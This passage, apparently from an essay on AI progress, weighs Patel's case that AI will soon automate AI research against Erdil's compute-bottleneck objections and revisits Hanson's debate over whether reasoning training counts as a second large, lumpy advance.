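The second reading explains more of what happened between 2024 and 2026. Companies would not have paid for thousands of practice environments if mathematics training were enough, and the fields that lagged are largely those where practice is hard to score. But it does not explain why the same method worked in so many fields, or why some gains carried over to fields where the model had not practiced. Most likely, training on checkable problems teaches a few general habits, such as checking work and trying another approach, which help wherever the model already knows the subject. For most of what else a field requires, the model still needs training in that field.

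### Patel and Erdil on AI research

By November 2026 Patel had changed his mind about timing. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he argues that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. AI has become extremely good at well-defined, checkable problems in mathematics, by combining persistence with knowledge of many neighbouring fields.
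2. The philosopher Toby Ord is right that AI shows little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new areas of mathematics. But it solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either.
3. Mathematicians care about theory for its own sake. AI companies mainly care whether a new method trains better models, which they can measure.
4. AI research therefore suits current models even better than mathematics does, and better AI researchers will soon supply whatever abilities models still lack.

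Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier because its components already existed. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still holds that current models lack basic learning abilities, but he thinks one strong tool, skill at checkable research, can be used to build the others. This argument doesn't depend on a single core. If he is right, progress in one field would lead to progress in all of them, which from outside would look much like the discovery of a core, even though each field might still need its own improvement.

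The third step is the most doubtful. Checking a proof in Lean takes little compute, but checking a training method means training a model with it. Small tests are not always enough, since the transformer's advantage looked modest in small models and grew with scale. OpenAI could try about 4,000 mathematical problems and fail at most of them, but nobody could afford that many full-sized training runs.

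Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that builds training environments, has long made this objection. He argued in 2025 that research needs experiments and data as well as clever researchers, so a large number of automated researchers would soon be held up by a shortage of computing power. He also thought that successes in mathematics give a misleading impression of how close AI is to doing everything else. He argued that each major ability of the deep-learning period, such as playing games, using language and reasoning, had taken roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power, and that several more were missing, including reliable work on long projects. The abilities Erdil describes are larger than Hanson's thousands of little things, but AI still gains them one after another.

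Jane Street, which hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011, announced a new panel on the same subject for October 2026, with Erdil as a speaker (Patel 2026, *Noam Brown*). The next month Erdil debated the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast. In Patel's summary (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Though he argued for slower progress, he still expected rapid gains, predicting that within a year AI would beat any video game sold on Steam and fold laundry at about human speed.

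Erdil's point about experiments seems stronger than his count of missing abilities, because nobody knows how to count abilities or whether the next will be as hard to add as the last. Patel has the stronger argument about how much narrow skill can achieve, since few people in 2024 would have expected a system that cannot run Epoch AI's office to settle the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Hanson's second large advance

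Hanson said that two large advances in a row would be better evidence of lumpy progress than AlphaGo Zero alone. Reasoning training is a stronger candidate for the second advance than AlphaZero or MuZero, because it improved many abilities of one system with almost no change in pretraining loss.

The advance in reasoning was less sudden than its results in mathematics suggest. OpenAI's models had been improving faster on Epoch AI's index since 2024, and two years at the new rate would equal about four at the old one. That would put the company two years ahead of its earlier trend, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity. The main idea was not new either, since AlphaGo had learned from wins and losses in 2016 and the basic mathematics of such training dates from the early 1990s.

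The advance also didn't give one team a lasting lead. DeepSeek matched o1 on many tests within months and published its method, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each solved famous problems with their own models. Reasoning training was broad enough to count as a second large advance, so AI progress has not consisted only of small steps. But it is much weaker evidence for a foom, because the gains came as several years of faster progress across the industry.
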